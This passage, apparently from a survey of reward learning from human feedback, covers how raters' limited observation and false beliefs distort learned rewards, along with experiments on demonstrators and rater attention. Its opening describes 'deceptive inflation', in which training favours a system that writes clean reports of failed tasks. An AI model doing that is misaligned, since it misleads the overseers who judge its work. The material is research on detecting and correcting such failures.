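If the task is too hard for the system, only the first two policies are available, and training favours the one that produces clean reports without succeeding. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that both the average overestimation error and the judged value are higher than under a reference policy. They use a definition of deception that requires systematically creating false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, so the system need not intend to deceive.

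If all four policies are available, training favours success with proof, although success with an ordinary report is worth a point more. This is overjustification, in which both the average underestimation error and the true value fall. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. The advisor is better informed, but the meeting is less useful because it leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

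They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training on the judged value favours a policy that isn't truly best over one that is. For any policy, the average judged value minus the average true value equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The favoured policy has a higher judged value and a lower true value than the truly best one, so this difference is larger for the favoured policy. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both.

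The theorem doesn't quantify the loss of true value, and it doesn't cover ties, which can be just as harmful. If proof took 3 points of effort instead of 1, success with proof would be worth only 7. The policy that always succeeds and the one that never does would then tie for the highest judged value, 8, so the learned reward would give the system no reason to succeed.

### Why more care doesn't help

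A rater who misses a difference through limited attention could find it by looking harder, but here the rater may already have used all the available evidence correctly. More care could even make the labels worse. If the rater who compares clean reports with the partial result became twice as decisive, the log odds of choosing the clean reports would rise from 2 to 4, and the rater would choose them 98% of the time instead of 88%.

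In Xing's terms, the missing information acts as a default term. Each output gets a bonus equal to how much the rater overestimates it, or a penalty equal to how much the rater underestimates it. The loop test can't detect this, just as it can't detect the clarity rater's omission. Raters who share the same belief will also agree with one another.

One can tell the two problems apart by asking whether the rater would judge differently given more time with the same material. If not, the rater needs other information, such as a record of what the system did, or perhaps more expertise. Lang and Forré's version of the theory also covers raters who see a complete mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct.

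### When the learner knows what the rater believes

A learner might do better if it knew what the rater sees and believes. Suppose it knows about the 80% belief but not what success and failure are worth to the rater. Call these values s and f. Comparisons reveal only differences, so the learner can fix the value of the visible partial result at 6. The rater's choices then show that a clean report is worth 8:

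0.8s + 0.2f = 8

The true values, s = 10 and f = 0, satisfy this equation. But s = 5 and f = 20 also satisfy it, and a system trained on those values would try to fail. More labels of the same kind can't rule out the second pair.

A second kind of report lets the learner work out the values of success, s, and failure, f. Suppose that after a report with a warning, the rater believes there is a 30% chance of success and rates the report 3. This gives a second equation, 0.3s + 0.7f = 3, and only s = 10 and f = 0 satisfy both equations. The learner recovers the true values even though the rater never finds out whether any attempt succeeded.

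Lang and colleagues prove the general condition. Let B be the operation that averages values under the rater's belief, and let Γ be the operation that adds up the rewards for individual situations into the value of a whole history. The choices determine the true values, up to a constant, exactly when

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

The left side, called the ambiguity, contains every change to the values that meets two conditions. The change must average to zero under the rater's belief whatever the rater sees (ker B), and some reward for individual situations must be able to produce it (im Γ). In the example with only clean reports, lowering s by 1 and raising f by 4 is such a change.

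The second requirement sometimes removes the ambiguity. In one of the paper's examples, two situations look identical to the rater but tend to last for different lengths of time, so the learner can work out the reward for each. In another, the ambiguity remains because two of three options look identical, and a reward that fits the rater's choices can rank one of the two first even if it is the worst option. Giving the learner the rater's belief can also lead to a worse result, if the learner picks a bad reward from those that fit when the standard method would have found the right policy.

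Lang and colleagues tested the approach in four settings across two small simulated tasks. The standard learner missed the best policy in all four. A learner that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. The simulated rater followed the model exactly, and the learner had the rater's exact beliefs. The test therefore supports the mathematics but doesn't show that the method would work with people.

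### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré describe raters' beliefs about features, because real raters don't assign probabilities to every possible history of a complex task. In their model, the true value of an output is the sum of its features' strengths, each weighted by how much the rater values that feature. The rater's score uses the same weights but replaces the actual strengths with the ones the rater believes the features have.

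One of their examples concerns security flaws in computer code. In a simplified version, the rater gives 2 points for a program that works and subtracts 5 if they notice a flaw.

| Program | Works | Has a flaw | Rater notices the flaw | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | yes | no | – | 2 |
| E | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| F | yes | yes | yes | −3 |

A standard learner given only the scores for D and E infers that flaws don't matter, just as it inferred that correctness didn't matter to the clarity rater. A learner that accounts for the rater missing the flaw in E can't infer anything about flaws from these scores, because any weight on flaws fits them, including a positive one.

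Adding F settles the question, because D shows that working is worth 2, so the flaw in F must subtract 5. The learner gets this right even though the rater still misjudges E. A standard learner that fits all three scores by least squares assumes that the rater noticed both flaws, so it estimates a penalty of only 2.5, halfway between 0 and 5.

In general, the learner can recover the true values if it can write the real features of every possible output as a weighted combination of the features the rater believed were present in the examples. Some prior knowledge of the rater's values can make up for missing examples. Without it, the learner can't recover the weight of a problem that no rater ever detects. Raters therefore have to notice each kind of problem at least some of the time, which is much less demanding than noticing every instance.

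### When the model of the rater's beliefs is wrong

Designers will never know a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. How small the belief errors must be depends on how much the rater's beliefs vary between observations.

Suppose the learner assumes that the rater's belief in success after a clean report is 70% instead of 80%, but correctly assumes 30% after a warning. It infers that success is worth 11.75 and failure −0.75, which is close to the truth. Now suppose the warning is milder, so the rater's belief falls only to 75% and the rater scores that report 7.5. With the same mistake about clean reports, the learner infers that success is worth 5 and failure 15. The rater prefers clean reports, but the learner assumes the rater associates them with a lower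 chance of success (70% against 75%), so it infers that the rater wants the task to fail. In this case, an error of ten percentage points is far too large for the theorem to apply.

Lang and Forré ask which inexact models still let the learner recover the true values exactly. A model is sufficient if it leaves no ambiguity and "covers" the true model, meaning that it can represent every combination of true values and feedback that the true model allows.

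In one example, a rater watches a hand press a button in a two-by-two grid. The rater sees the grid only from below and cares only about where the hand is relative to the button. A model that treats every arrangement separately still recovers the reward if it requires rotated and mirrored arrangements to have equal rewards. Without that requirement, the model still covers the truth, but some ambiguity remains. A more flexible model is thus more likely to cover the truth but also more likely to leave several rewards that fit.

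This result gives no guarantee for a learner whose model fails to cover the truth. The standard learner in the code example has this problem because it assumes the rater saw the flaw in E. Lang and Forré do not bound the error this can cause, and they leave an approximate version of the theory to future work.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, do give such a limit for a related problem, in which it is the learner that lacks information. For example, it might see a user's words but have to estimate the user's goals with an imperfect model. Their limit on the reward error has two parts, one from having too few comparisons and one from the imperfect model. More comparisons shrink only the first. The proof requires the hidden state to change randomly enough for old errors to fade, since they could otherwise build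 up from step to step.

For raters, Lang and Forré suggest building the belief model from a large AI model. The model's internal representations would supply the features, and a second version of the model would imitate what the rater believes. This version might be the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or a less capable one from earlier in its training. Lang and Forré call the imitation step the most speculative part of their proposal, and they haven't tested it. The model may predict what a rater would say while its internal representations still encode a flaw the rater missed. The learner would then repeat the standard learner's mistake of treating the rater's score as if the rater had seen the flaw.

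## Experiments with human demonstrators

Researchers can test models of people's mistaken beliefs more easily with demonstrators than with raters, because they can compare what a person did with what would have worked. Video games suit this especially well, since researchers know the rules exactly.

### Misjudging the physics of a game

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft gently between two flags, which were placed in one of nine positions. People often crashed, and they played as though gravity were weaker than it was.

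Reddy and colleagues assumed that each player acted sensibly given the physics the player had in mind, and tried to infer that physics. Their method compares candidate versions of the game and picks the one in which a noisy-rational player would be most likely to press the recorded keys. It only works if the player's intended landing site is already known, and it works better with several landing sites. With a single site, any play could be explained by the player believing that every key led straight to the flags.

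Seven settings, including engine power and speed, control the physics of the game. The version that best explained people's play ran more slowly than the real game and had smaller forces.

To check this estimate, Reddy and colleagues built an assistant. When the player pressed a key, the assistant used the slower game to predict where the player expected to go, then chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. Each person played 45 games with the assistant and 45 without it. With the assistant, people landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. They also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

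| Statement | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| I understood how to complete the task | 6.42 | 6.75 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

The players knew what they were supposed to do, so a learner that treated the crashes as evidence of what they wanted would be badly wrong. The whole group also seems to have shared the same mistake. The assistant relied on a model fitted to earlier participants' games, and fitting the model to each player's own games later produced the same result. Averaging over more players like these would therefore not remove the mistake.

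However, Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference only on simulated demonstrators in a seven-by-seven grid, not on human play. The simulated demonstrators had the controls mixed up, so that pressing "left" might move them down. A standard learner could not recover the reward from their behaviour, but a learner that first worked out the mix-up could. A third learner, which estimated the reward and the mix-up at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the second.

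Hong and colleagues, whose theorems bound the reward error by the error in the learner's model of the demonstrator, also collected games of Lunar Lander from ten people, recruited from their own lab and the wider AI research group at Berkeley. These players misjudged gravity too. They tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, particularly when the landing pad was far from the middle.

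The unknown reward in this experiment was a single number, the pad's horizontal position. A learner that assumes skilled play would tend to place the pad too close to where the lander came down. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the ten players' pooled games and used it as the demonstrator. The learner modeled the demonstrator as a mixture of near-optimal play and this same program. As they raised the program's share of the mixture, the error in the inferred position fell, and a small error in the model never produced a very large error in the reward.

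This result is encouraging, but the test is easy. When the mixture is all imitation, the learner's model and the demonstrator are the same program, so the model must be right. The experiment shows only that nothing goes badly wrong as the mixture approaches that point. It doesn't show how designers would get such a good model of people in a task where they don't already know what people want. And because the players could see the pad, the experiment doesn't cover a demonstrator who overlooks something they value.

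### Three explanations for one crash

A misjudgment of gravity is only one possible reason for these crashes. The player might have ignored a relevant feature, such as the speed of descent, or might have known exactly what to do and been unable to do it with the controls. In the recorded key presses, each of these can look like a player who doesn't mind crashing. Simple tests could help to tell them apart:

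| Cause | What happens in the game | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored feature | The player watches the flags and never checks the speed of descent | Display the speed prominently |
| False belief | The player watches the speed but expects gravity to be weaker | Ask where the lander will fall if nobody touches the controls |
| Clumsy interface | The player knows which thruster to fire but can't press the keys in time | Pause the game before each key press |

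The cause of a demonstrator's errors affects whether they recur in other settings. Someone who misjudges gravity will make similar mistakes in any task with the same physics, however good the controls are, but a person struggling with the keys may do well with a joystick.

Reddy and colleagues' data don't show whether players held a false belief about gravity or simply reacted too slowly. A slower game has weaker forces but also gives the player more time to react, so slow reactions would fit the estimate about as well as a false belief. The assistant's success doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because the assistant cut the lander's average speed by 30%, which would help in both cases. Reddy and colleagues attribute many of the crashes to unintuitive thruster controls and the fast pace of the game. They also point out that a player might know the physics perfectly but plan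 with a simplified version because the full calculation is too hard. That would be a task construal rather than a false belief.

Asking demonstrators how well they understand a robot may not reveal much. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, had people steer a robot arm by pointing a finger at a webcam, and made the arm drift in one direction. They used data from 12 people to model how an operator's beliefs change with practice, then used the model to teach ten others. The robot exaggerated its drift at first so that the operator would notice and correct for it sooner. The operators' commands came closer to the best possible ones than when they practised without this help. Yet they did not report understanding the robot any better, or finding it easier to control. They may not have noticed the difference because each session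 lasted only a few minutes.

Tian and colleagues could not observe people's beliefs directly, so they used the quality of people's commands as a proxy. They warn that if a person has some other bias, such as short-sightedness, it will appear in the fitted model as a belief about the robot. Their results also raise a problem for learners that pool a person's demonstrations. If beliefs change within minutes, the first and last demonstrations may need different explanations, even though the person wanted the same thing throughout.

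### People teaching robots

Studies of robot teaching offer some evidence on all three causes, although it mostly consists of side observations from small experiments.

*Learning to Pick at Non-Zero-Velocity from Interactive Demonstrations* (2021) provides the clearest case of an interface distorting behaviour. Ten people without special training taught a robot arm to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. When the researchers asked them to guide the arm through the task quickly, they generally needed more than five seconds. But when they could demonstrate at a comfortable speed and then correct the robot's attempts, those who succeeded taught it to finish in 3.4 seconds on average. A learner that relied only on the demonstrations might infer that people prefer robots to move slowly, even though the participants had been asked for speed and could not achieve it by hand.

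Some movements that look like errors have a purpose. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) collected one demonstration from each of 40 people, who used a robot to pour toppings on ice cream. Thirty-four succeeded, in many different ways. Fourteen people shook the jar slightly to check that the gripper was holding it, and 17 poured out a little first to see whether the jar was in the right place. They were gathering information that they would probably already have had if they had held the jar themselves. The noisy-rational model treats such movements as random slips, and a more flexible learner might wrongly infer that people value shaking the jar.

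Evidence of neglected features is harder to find. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), people remotely operated a laboratory robot. They reported concentrating on speed and avoiding collisions, and began to recognize two other dangers only from the third attempt: stretching the arm too far and moving it into a position where it loses some of its freedom of movement. Everyone succeeded by the sixth attempt. When the researchers then gave them a path to imitate, the success rate fell temporarily, possibly because people concentrated on the path and gave less attention to the risks.

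This looks like feature neglect, and a learner trained on the first two attempts could easily infer that operators don't mind overstretching the arm. But a novice may not know that overstretching causes trouble, in which case the problem is a false belief about the robot. We can't tell which explanation is right from the operators' accounts of what they were thinking about.

*How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) used a better design. Eight people did the same tasks first with their own hand, then taught them by moving the arm by hand, with a joystick and with gestures. If a person takes an odd route only with the joystick, the joystick is probably the cause, whereas an omission that appears in every version probably comes from the person. About 4% of the 168 demonstrations were unsafe for the robot or the equipment. However, the researchers had told people what to watch for, such as keeping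 clear of the camera mount, so these demonstrations can't show what people would have overlooked without those instructions.

Eye-tracking could provide more direct evidence of attention. *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (2019) recorded where 20 people looked while they taught a robot to pour and to place objects, and obtained usable data from 16 of them on each task. A person who never looks at an object has probably left it out of their plan, though people may also look at an object without considering it.

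*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) cites a common classification of bad demonstrations by five sources: unnecessary actions, incorrect actions, unmotivated actions, too narrow a range of situations, and a wrongly specified intention. This classification is less useful here because most of the categories describe what is wrong with the recording, not what caused it. An incorrect action, for example, could come from a neglected feature, a false belief or a bad joystick.

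People who write example answers for language models are also demonstrators, but none of these experiments involved writing. The same three causes could apply to writing. A writer who gives no source for a claim may not have thought about sources, may wrongly believe the claim is common knowledge, or may have had no time or tool to look one up. A learner given only the answer can't distinguish these causes from one another, or from a belief that sources are unnecessary.

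### Fitting one number for reliability

A learner could estimate how reliable a person's feedback is and trust it accordingly, without identifying each cause of error. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, using the noisy-rational model. In this model, the rationality level is a number that multiplies every difference in value between options before the learner calculates how people will choose. At zero, the model predicts random choices, and as the level rises, the predicted choices approach perfect ones. Many researchers set it to 1 for every kind of feedback.

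Overestimating a person's rationality level is worse than underestimating it. Suppose a person slips and picks an option that is two points worse than the alternative. At a rationality level of 1, this choice has a probability of 12% under the true reward, so the learner can accept it as a slip. At a level of 5, the probability is only 0.005%, so the learner nearly rules out the true reward and prefers one under which the slip was a good choice. If the person never slips, underestimating the level still leaves the true reward among those that best fit the data.

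Ghosal and colleagues first ran simulations in grids of coloured tiles. The learner estimated the rationality level from feedback on rewards it already knew, then used this level to infer an unknown reward. When the simulated people made many random errors, this worked much better than assuming a level of 1, and almost as well as knowing the true level. It also helped with some systematic biases, including short-sightedness, but not with demonstrators who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. In the worst cases, all the candidate rewards fitted the biased behaviour about equally badly, and no choice of level could identify the true one.

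In the simulations, demonstrations were also more informative than comparisons when people chose well, but less informative when they chose erratically, even with the same rationality level for both. An erratic demonstrator can do many things that reveal little about the reward, whereas a comparison limits people to two options, which a designer can choose to be informative.

The human part of the study was much smaller, with seven people each giving 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons, covering five known rewards. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made demonstrating difficult by running the game at six steps per second and having the player's marker keep sliding in its last direction unless the player pressed a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

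| Feedback | Effect of fitting the level, compared with assuming 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Better inference | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No clear difference | 0.34 |
| Learner chooses which to request | Much better inference | 0.0001 |

People's comparisons were already nearly perfect, so there was little to correct. The large benefit in the last row fits the simulations, in which a learner that knows demonstrations are unreliable can ask for comparisons instead. But this result doesn't show that comparisons are generally more reliable, because the researchers built one easy interface and one hard one. Someone comparing two long answers, for example, gets no count of the errors in each.

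A rationality level also can't represent an ignored feature. It suits the tired rater from the opening example, but for a demonstrator who avoids red tiles and never notices blue ones, lowering the level weakens the evidence about both colours without restoring the missing weight on blue. The feedback used to estimate the level could reveal this omission, because the correct weight on blue is known when that feedback is collected. But if only a single number is fitted to the feedback, the omission would appear as general unreliability. The method also assumes that people can adopt a reward they are given and act on it as they would on their own reward, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge is difficult in some settings.

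### Doing a task and showing it

Even a demonstrator who notices everything, has no false beliefs and uses perfect controls may reveal little about their values, because efficient behaviour shows only the preferences that affect the quickest route. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked whether people behave differently when they know someone is trying to learn from them.

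In their theory, a person who is showing a task picks a path according to what an observer would infer from it:

P(path | reward) ∝ P(observer infers the reward | path)^α

A higher α means the person tries harder to be informative. Suppose there are two equally long routes to a goal, one over white tiles, which are always safe, and one over orange tiles, which may be safe or lose two points. If orange is safe, someone who is just doing the task takes either route half the time. If orange is dangerous, they take the white route 88% of the time under the noisy-rational model. An observer who starts with even odds therefore puts the chance that orange is safe at 81% after seeing the orange route and 36% after seeing the white one. Someone trying to show that orange is safe takes the orange route 69% of the time when α is 1 and 98% of the time when α is 5.

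The main experiment used three colours, each of which could be safe or dangerous, and the analysis covered 58 people. All of them knew which colours were safe. Half earned points by reaching a goal. The other half also knew that another person would watch their path and then apply what it taught in a different grid, and that the observer's points would add to the demonstrator's bonus.

People showing the task took detours over different safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available. On average, they returned to already visited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people just doing the task, but they earned no fewer points. Extra randomness does not explain the difference, since the theory of showing fitted their paths better than a noisy planner did, even when the researchers allowed the planner to be very noisy.

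Ho, Littman and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. It recovered the rewards more accurately from the people who were showing the task, although it assumed that everyone was just doing it. It probably helped that the researchers didn't allow the algorithm to give any colour a positive weight, so it could not infer from a loop over orange tiles that the person enjoyed them. A learner without this restriction might make that mistake.

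Human observers benefited as well. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, showed the same paths to new participants and asked which colours were safe. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high for paths from people who were showing the task. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by a further factor of only about 1.14. Most of the benefit therefore came from the paths themselves, which is encouraging for designers whose algorithms can't take a demonstrator's intentions into account.

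Designers might get better demonstrations just by telling people that a learner will use their actions to work out what matters. But the experiment made better demonstrations easy to give, because detours lost no points and each person had a short list of the features that mattered. A demonstrator can't draw attention to a feature they have overlooked, and someone who tries to be clear may teach a false belief more convincingly.

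Demonstrators and learners may also notice different things. *Show or Tell?* compared demonstrations with verbal instructions in a cooperative teaching game, and found that when the teacher and the learner perceived different things, instructions lost more of their effectiveness than demonstrations did. But demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) combines demonstrations with language by having the robot explain which part of the task it doesn't understand, so that the person can demonstrate that part.

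## Experiments on what raters read, notice and miss

A demonstrator's path at least shows where the person went, but a preference label doesn't show which sentences the rater read. Some researchers now use the mouse or an eye-tracker to record raters as they work. Others change the answers or insert errors, and count how many errors raters catch.

### Where raters stop reading

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed recordings of what raters read. The researchers recruited 300 people online and gave each ten pairs of answers to judge. Their dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs from a public collection of helpfulness comparisons, and three people judged each pair. The interface blurred all the text, so participants had to move the mouse over words to read them. A word counted as read if the mouse stayed on it for at least 0.16 seconds.

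By this measure, participants read 59% of the words in the prompts and 55% of the words in the answers. They didn't necessarily ignore the rest, since readers spend almost no time on words like "a" and "the". Participants rarely skipped words at the beginning of an answer but skipped more towards the end, especially in the answer they rejected. On average, they skipped 21.7 words of the rejected answer and 15.6 of the chosen one. These counts must use a narrower definition of skipping, because the 55% figure would leave about 60 words unread in an answer of average length.

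De Langis and colleagues suggest that people often recognize the weaker answer early and stop reading it. But raters may also reject an answer because they stopped early and missed its later merits. The recordings can't distinguish between these explanations, because participants chose how far to read.

The blurred text may have exaggerated the skipping. In a pilot study, seven of the 20 people who commented on the mouse-tracking complained that it slowed them down, and people probably read less when reading takes more effort. On the other hand, the instructions asked participants to read both answers carefully, and the researchers left out the longest tenth of the pairs. Raters with longer texts and less explicit instructions might skip more.

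*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for ordinary text, using webcam recordings of 59 crowd workers who asked language models about topics of their choice and rated the replies. On average, they gave more attention to the early part of a reply than to the rest. They finished short replies quickly and reread them, but moved slowly through long ones and spent more of their time near the beginning.

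Layout also affected how people read. When two replies appeared side by side, people concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand reply, but on the end of the first line and the start of the following lines in the left-hand one. They also read the left-hand reply faster. The same sentence may therefore get more or less attention depending on its side of the screen.

Workers varied widely around these averages. Some read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then went back, and some barely read the reply at all. Chang and colleagues had already removed 24 of the original 83 workers after checking how much of the text people viewed and how well they summarized the conversation. A preference dataset collected without such checks would probably include more raters who barely read.

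### Agreement without thorough reading

The participants in PreferRead didn't agree very often. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.25. If the two options were equally popular, two raters would agree on about five pairs in eight.

Raters who disagreed read slightly more slowly than raters who agreed (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and more often went back and forth between the two answers. But both groups read about the same share of the words (57% for raters who disagreed, 58% for those who agreed). De Langis and colleagues take this to mean that skimming doesn't necessarily harm label quality.

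This conclusion assumes that agreement is a sign of quality, which may not be true if raters skip the same things. In the opening example, answer P is clearer, but answer Q is correct and has the higher true reward. Suppose a reader can tell that Q is correct only from its last few lines. A rater who stops early judges by clarity alone and chooses P 73% of the time, while one who finishes chooses Q 88% of the time.

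| Two raters | Chance that they agree |
|---|---|
| Both stop early | 61% |
| Both finish | 79% |
| One stops early, one finishes | 32% |

Two raters who stop early agree almost twice as often as a mixed pair, although the mixed pair reads more. If 60% of all raters stop early, those who finish make up 41% of the raters in agreeing pairs and 39% of the raters in disagreeing pairs. Agreeing and disagreeing pairs would therefore have read almost the same amount, as in PreferRead. Yet raters overall would choose Q only 51% of the time, instead of the 88% expected if everyone finished, and a learner would infer that the two answers were almost equally good.

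Raters can therefore agree because they skipped the same text, and this is easy to miss when comparing how much people read. It is less clear whether this happened in PreferRead. The skipping clustered near the ends of answers, which makes shared omissions more likely. Raters who agreed also focused on slightly more of the same words. Of the words that at least one of two raters focused on, both focused on 16% if they agreed and 13% if they disagreed.

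That difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Even a real difference would be ambiguous, since careful raters might agree because they had all found the decisive sentence. A better test would use pairs in which the researchers know which answer is better and where in the text the reason appears.

More encouragingly, participants returned to the prompt or to one of the answers after leaving it in 54% of trials, and this was more common among raters who agreed. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the rejected answer in 25%. Of the participants who re-read anything, 74% went back to their chosen answer last. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting, but a rater who checks only the favoured answer won't discover a merit they missed in the other one.

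### What gaze predicts

Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, tested whether people's gaze predicts which option they will choose, but not whether it reveals what they care about. They showed 30 people two AI-generated images for the same prompt, side by side, and tracked their eyes as they chose the one they preferred. Each person made 60 choices, taking about 11 seconds each.

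People divided their gaze about equally between the images until the last second before they pressed a key. They then looked increasingly at the image they were about to choose, and by the moment of the choice they were looking at it about 80% of the time. A simple statistical model could predict the choice from the last place a person looked. It could also predict the choice, less accurately, from the rest of the recording, because people looked at the chosen image for slightly longer overall (2.30 seconds against 2.13) and returned to it more often.

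Chang and colleagues made similar predictions for written replies, using both gaze and mouse movements.

| Study | Information used | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, images | Last place looked at | 76% |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, images | Gaze without the last look | 68% |
| Chang and colleagues, replies | Text only | 55% |
| Chang and colleagues, replies | Text, gaze and mouse | 64% |

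The last figure is probably somewhat high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements using all their data, including the parts on which they then tested the predictions. Without this selection, the same method reached 61%, still better than the text-only models, which did little better than guessing. The text was unhelpful partly because the replies came from strong models and seldom contained errors obvious to someone new to the topic.

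One useful measurement was how far a person read into a reply. The further they read, the more likely they were to prefer it. This fits the skipped endings in PreferRead and has the same two possible explanations. People may keep reading because they already like a reply, or they may come to prefer it after seeing more of its merits.

Predicting a choice from gaze doesn't require knowing why the person made it. For example, someone who has already decided on the left-hand image may look at it last, while pressing the key. That last look is a result of the preference and contains no information about what produced it. Papadopoulos and colleagues didn't analyse which parts of the images people looked at, so their data can't show whether anyone noticed a detail such as a hand with six fingers.

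Longer looks don't always indicate a preference either. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eye movements of 24 people in a laboratory as they read and rated answers one after another. Participants spent more time per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones, the reverse of the pattern for images, but the difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

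Clumsy or confusing sentences take longer to read, which may explain this result. The preferred answers were also longer, so people could have spent more time on them in total but less on each word. However, the "preferred" and "rejected" labels came from an earlier dataset, not from the people whose eyes the researchers tracked, so the study can't show how people's reading relates to their own choices.

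Gaze may be more useful for finding uncertain judgments. In the image study, people switched between the images 0.38 times a second when they reported low confidence and 0.31 when they reported high confidence. The number of switches correctly distinguished high-confidence choices from the rest 66% of the time, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing "not confident". In PreferRead, too, people who moved back and forth between the answers were more likely to disagree.

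But switching, like the response times in Xing's analysis of tilted bars, doesn't distinguish a close pair from one with a difference the rater suspects but can't find. A rater who suspects nothing has no reason to switch, so raters may look quick and confident on the comparisons that mislead a learner most.

### Looking without noticing

People can look directly at something and still not notice it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of mistakes in reading medical scans, describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for small growths called nodules. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, although eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

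The radiologists were looking for bright nodules and the gorilla was dark, so their idea of the task probably led them to dismiss it. *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making*, a review of research on gaze and choice, describes the same effect in consumer decisions. People may look at a product feature without noticing it because their attention is on something else.

People can also notice something and give it no weight, or weigh it in an unexpected direction. In one PreferRead trial, an answer to a question about which flavourings go well with beef patties included an off-topic claim that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon". The participant spent an unusually long time on this phrase, then chose the answer that contained it. The recording shows that the phrase caught their attention, but not whether it amused them, counted against the answer or made no difference.

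So a designer can't infer a rater's values from where the rater looked. Recordings are better evidence of what raters left out than of how they weighed what they took in. If a rater never looked at the paragraph with the wrong figure, the figure can't have affected the judgment, except through what the rater guessed was there.

### Confident wording

When raters say which answer they prefer, it's hard to tell whether they overlooked an error or didn't mind it. Asking them whether an answer contains a factual error avoids this ambiguity, because missing one is a mistake whatever the rater values. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early experiment that took this approach.

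They gave language models of the time a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers then marked each answer for several kinds of error, without seeing the instruction. The workers had a way to find factual errors, because their guidelines told them to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. These are the percentages of answers that each group marked as wrong, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request:

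| Style of answer | Factual error: crowd | Factual error: researchers | Misstates the request: crowd | Misstates the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the answers became more confident, the researchers found more factual errors and the crowd workers found fewer. If the researchers' rates are right, the workers caught at most 57% of the factual errors in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in authoritative ones. These are upper limits because the workers may have marked some errors that weren't real.

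The researchers' own rates are less certain than the fall in the crowd's rate, which comes from a much larger set of answers. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to about two answers. They also knew the purpose of the study, and they acknowledge that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased.

Hosking and colleagues controlled the instruction, so their experiment shows that asking a model for a more confident style made workers report fewer errors. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of tone, because the cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims. A stricter test would present the same claims in different words.

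In a separate experiment, one group of workers marked errors while another gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. A learner fitted to these scores would also give accuracy a low weight.

The low weight has at least three possible explanations. The scorers may not have cared much about accuracy, or they may have cared but not checked. The error marks may also have been unreliable, since they came from crowd workers, who in the other experiment missed most of the factual errors in ordinary answers. Random mistakes in the marks would make errors seem to matter less than they did.

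One result suggests that people cared about errors but hadn't checked for them. The workers who marked errors also gave overall scores, and these scores were more closely related to the errors than were the scores of people who hadn't seen the list. Perhaps the list drew their attention to problems they would otherwise have overlooked. But because these workers both marked the errors and gave the scores, their first impression of an answer could have affected both.

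Raters' judgment of one quality can affect their judgment of another, even when they are asked about each separately. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that the model had written for a different request. Workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though the guidelines told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

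*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also found that evaluators depended heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and concluded that fluent, well-referenced writing could hide factual mistakes.

### Length and explanations

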